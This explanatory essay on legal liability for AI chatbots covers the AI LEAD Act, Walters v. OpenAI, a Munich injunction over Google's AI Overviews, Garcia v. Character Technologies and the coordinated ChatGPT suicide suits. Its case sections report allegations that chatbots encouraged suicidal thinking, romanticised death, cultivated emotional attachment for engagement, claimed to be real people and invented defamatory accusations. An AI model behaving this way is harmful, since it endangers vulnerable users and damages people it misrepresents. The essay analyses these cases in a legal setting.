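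According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer was a party, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. If the developer was bankrupt or outside that jurisdiction, the deployer could be held liable in its place and try to recover the money from it later.

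If a clinic offered patients an unmodified general chatbot and never checked its answers about doses, the clinic would be the natural first defendant on Lemley's account. Under the bill, the clinic would probably leave the federal case while the developer stayed, even if the clinic made the careless decision. Under Lewis's reasoning, a court would ask who could have found and reduced the danger, which might be both the clinic and the developer. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so a state negligence claim against the clinic might survive.

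Peter Welch and Angus King joined the bill as cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. In June, PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated on 3 August, includes only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Bergmayer's essay and Lewis's statement came out well before the AI LEAD Act, so neither is an endorsement of it.

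### When Bergmayer would reconsider

Bergmayer wrote in *Sorry Sydney* that "we can revisit" liability if the benefits of language models become apparent and frivolous litigation costs seem to be holding them back.

In early 2023 Bergmayer considered the benefits of AI speculative. He had used ChatGPT a little and thought it was mostly "a fun toy", a description that is now out of date. Ramakrishnan cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that AI is reaching more people than ever, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and a Bloomberg report that puts AI spending by large US technology companies above $700 billion for 2026. Spending shows what companies hope to earn, and even high revenue would not show that the public gains more than it loses. But AI's uses are now clear enough to meet Bergmayer's first condition.

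The evidence for the second is much weaker. AI companies have worked without a clear shield since Perault wrote, and they have not narrowed deployment dramatically. The best-known lawsuits don't look frivolous either. Ramakrishnan lists a dozen against chatbot companies, several of them over suicides, and reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases. Settlements don't prove that the claims were sound, but in March juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable under consumer-protection and product-liability laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *April 2026* newsletter. Those cases were not about chatbots, but they suggest that juries take claims about the design of online products seriously.

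The growth of the largest companies is weak evidence about startups, which were Perault's main concern. A company that gives up before launch leaves no court record, and Perault himself asked researchers to measure such losses. Liability may also worry developers with plenty of money. In its published principles for its model Claude, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Anthropic warns against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". This shows the company recognises the danger of such caution, but not that frivolous suits cause it. Bergmayer's condition also leaves out the cost of defending a serious claim that eventually fails, which could close a small company just as easily.

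## How defamation and product-liability claims have fared in court

Bergmayer does not appear to have commented on any of the cases in which courts have applied ordinary tort law to chatbots, but those cases test his view that tort law can restrain reckless AI companies. OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia without relying on Section 230. The product-liability cases have so far led to settlements and preliminary rulings, and dozens of suits are pending.

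### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise an online legal complaint, and ChatGPT answered that it accused Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI, which ended the case without a trial. OpenAI's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini (2025) call it the first defamation case against a generative AI company over its output. They say Cason ruled on "multiple independent grounds", any one of which would have defeated Walters's claim.

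Cason ruled for OpenAI partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as fact, as the law firm Covington reports in *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it can get facts wrong, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). The journalist also admitted that he had not believed the answer, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

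Walters also failed to prove fault. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning knowing or reckless falsehood. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the decision as implying that a company cannot have acted with actual malice if it has taken steps to reduce made-up answers. Cason also refused to hold a company automatically liable for every false answer its model gives. Every developer knows that its model sometimes invents things, so the opposite rule would have come close to strict liability for defamation.

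The last ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had lost nothing, and he had not asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can claim punitive damages.

The result partly addresses Perault's fear of endless litigation, because a judge rejected a weak claim under ordinary defamation law. But the case took about two years, and the court had earlier refused to dismiss it. Goldman worries that later cases could be expensive because the judge considered industry standards, which the two sides can dispute at length.

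A private person with real losses would have a much better claim. A dentist whom an AI summary confuses with a fraudster could show actual damage if patients believed the summary and left, and would not usually have to prove actual malice. It is less clear how far a general warning would protect the company when readers do believe the answer. If such a warning were always enough, a company could avoid liability for almost any falsehood by admitting in advance that its product makes mistakes.

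### The Munich injunction against Google

Google did worse in Germany. On 28 May 2026 a Munich regional court held it directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews and granted an interim injunction, as Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). The overviews had wrongly linked two publishers to subscription scams. In its written reasons, the court found that the overviews were newly worded and made claims that appeared in none of the sources. It added that treating them like search results would leave the people they harmed without a legal remedy. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

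The court's first two reasons closely resemble Bergmayer's argument that a generated answer is new information. But the remedy explains much of the difference from *Walters*. The publishers wanted Google to stop repeating the claims, and German law does not require proof of carelessness or financial loss for such an order. Walters's failure to prove fault or damages would therefore not have defeated a similar request in Munich. The injunction doesn't compensate the publishers for past harm, however, so it falls short of Bergmayer's principle that companies should pay for the costs they impose on others.

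Google said on 12 June that it would appeal and described the errors as "specific and narrow", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The appeal still appeared to be undecided in early December. Not all German courts agree with the Munich judges. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* describes a Berlin decision from early June, in a different kind of dispute, that treated AI Overviews as another form of search result. On that view, Google is only indirectly responsible for them and has limited liability.

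### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities and professionals such as therapists. Sewell became deeply attached to a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character, and in February 2024 he died by suicide moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

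In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. Judge Anne Conway had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so she decided only which claims Florida law allows.

The company argued that Character.AI was a service, so product-liability law did not apply. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. They have rejected product claims over violent video games and the *Dungeons & Dragons* books because the alleged harm came from what the works expressed. Some of Garcia's complaints also concerned expression, namely the sexual conversations and what the characters said about suicide. But she also objected that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems and did not let users exclude indecent content. Another complaint was that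 the company had programmed its characters to imitate people, with hesitations such as "Uhm" and the dots that appear when somebody is typing. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects like these, rather than from the ideas it expressed.

Conway relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a Florida trial court considered a claim that Lyft's app had distracted a driver and caused a crash. The court treated the app as a product because the plaintiff blamed its design, and the ideas in it had nothing to do with the crash. Design and ideas are harder to separate in a chatbot. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but almost any harmful conversation with a chatbot depends on some design decision. If courts accepted that link too easily, the exception for ideas would rarely apply.

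Conway also allowed the negligence claim. Florida law imposes a duty of care on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others that they are in a position to control, and she held that releasing the app could meet that test. She found no authority for another argument for a duty, that the company had the kind of control over Sewell that a hospital has over a patient. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. Her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and the company had not directed it at her.

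Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that the company had contributed technology and computing power, and that its researchers had already identified the dangers. Conway allowed her to pursue Google as the maker of a component and for aiding Character Technologies. If other courts agree, a developer that supplies the model behind another company's chatbot may have to defend a lawsuit even if it did not run the service.

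The parties settled in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed the distinction between the app and the ideas in it.

### Raine and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at 16. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. More families sued, and in February 2026 an order in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together suits from San Francisco and Los Angeles. *Raine* was one of eight cases in the motion that led to the order. Five of the eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

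By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most combine claims of strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that it is a product and that design choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are defects.

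No court in the coordinated cases appears to have ruled on that question yet. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a University of Minnesota law-journal article, it is unclear whether strict liability will apply, because courts have usually treated software as a service. Judge Schulman might find *Garcia* persuasive, but it does not bind him because it is a Florida trial court's ruling on Florida law. If he sides with OpenAI, the families would lose their strict-liability claims and have to rely on negligence.

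In a separate federal case in San Francisco over a murder-suicide, the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT's design fed a mentally unwell man's delusions and led him to violence. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause the case while a similar one continued in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable.

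*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A deception claim can succeed whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and Judge Conway let one go ahead in *Garcia* because some Character.AI characters allegedly insisted that they were real people. If the states win, existing law will have worked, but largely through consumer protection rather than the tort law that Bergmayer emphasises.

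### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

A family that proves a defect or carelessness must still prove that it caused the death. They usually have to show that the death would not have happened without it and that a death of this kind was foreseeable. According to the Minnesota article, the negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and many of the people in these cases were probably already in distress when they turned to the chatbot. In its answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

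The families have unusually detailed evidence because the conversations are in writing. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father says the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. The family's suit alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and that, after Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services. The transcripts can show what he read and how he replied, but not what he would have done if the chatbot had responded differently.

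In a design claim, this comparison depends on the alleged defect. If the defect is a missing age check, the family has to show that a check would have kept the child off the app. If it is the failure to end a dangerous conversation, they have to show that ending it would have made a difference. A jury might find this likely if a chatbot encouraged someone for weeks, but less likely if it gave one bad answer among many good ones.

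Causation is even harder to prove when a user hurts someone else. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. The plaintiff can cite Judge Conway's broad view of foreseeable risk, but she also has to connect the chatbot's answers to another person's decision to commit a crime.

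### The First Amendment objection

Tort law can restrict speech as effectively as a statute, since a company may withdraw lawful material for fear of paying damages. Character Technologies therefore argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because its users had a right to receive the chatbots' output. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway replied that it had not explained why words put together by a language model were expressive in the same way.

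The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech nonprofit, calls the judge's analysis "cursory". FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* objects that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. FIRE asked the court to allow an immediate appeal, arguing in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early rulings on a new technology influence later ones and that delay would discourage people from speaking. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital-rights nonprofit, jointly raised the First Amendment objection too.

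FIRE is right that the words deserve some protection, because readers have an interest in a story or an argument even when software wrote it. But even if chatbot output is speech, a plaintiff like the dentist could still sue over a damaging falsehood, because defamation law operates within First Amendment limits. FIRE's objection is a greater threat to negligence and product-liability claims based on the ideas a chatbot expressed.

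The company relied on its users' right to receive speech, which also let it avoid saying that the words were its own. Saying so would have been awkward for any AI company that might later want to argue under Section 230 that someone else was the author.

The main reply to the objection comes from Conway's reasoning that the app could be a product. A court can decide whether an app should check ages or let users report problems without deciding which ideas are acceptable. This reasoning works less well for the chatbot's human mannerisms. A chatbot says "Uhm" because of how its maker built it, but nobody would call a novel defective because a character says the same thing. Plaintiffs also face a trade-off. The alleged defects that are easiest to separate from speech, such as a missing age check, are often the hardest to connect to a death. The chatbot's words are easier to connect to a death,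 but a claim based on them is more vulnerable to a First Amendment defense.

Public Knowledge takes a position close to Conway's, though this is the organisation's view and not necessarily Bergmayer's. It supports liability for harmful design features when a court can separate them from content. It also fears that some child-safety rules for chatbots would restrict speech, so it agreed with the veto of the California bill. Separating design from content would be difficult in the Habib case. The family objects to "dark philosophical statements" and also alleges that ChatGPT produced them to keep Mathias engaged. A court could judge a design that rewards engagement without judging Stoic philosophy, but much of the evidence of how that design affected him would be the philosophical conversations.
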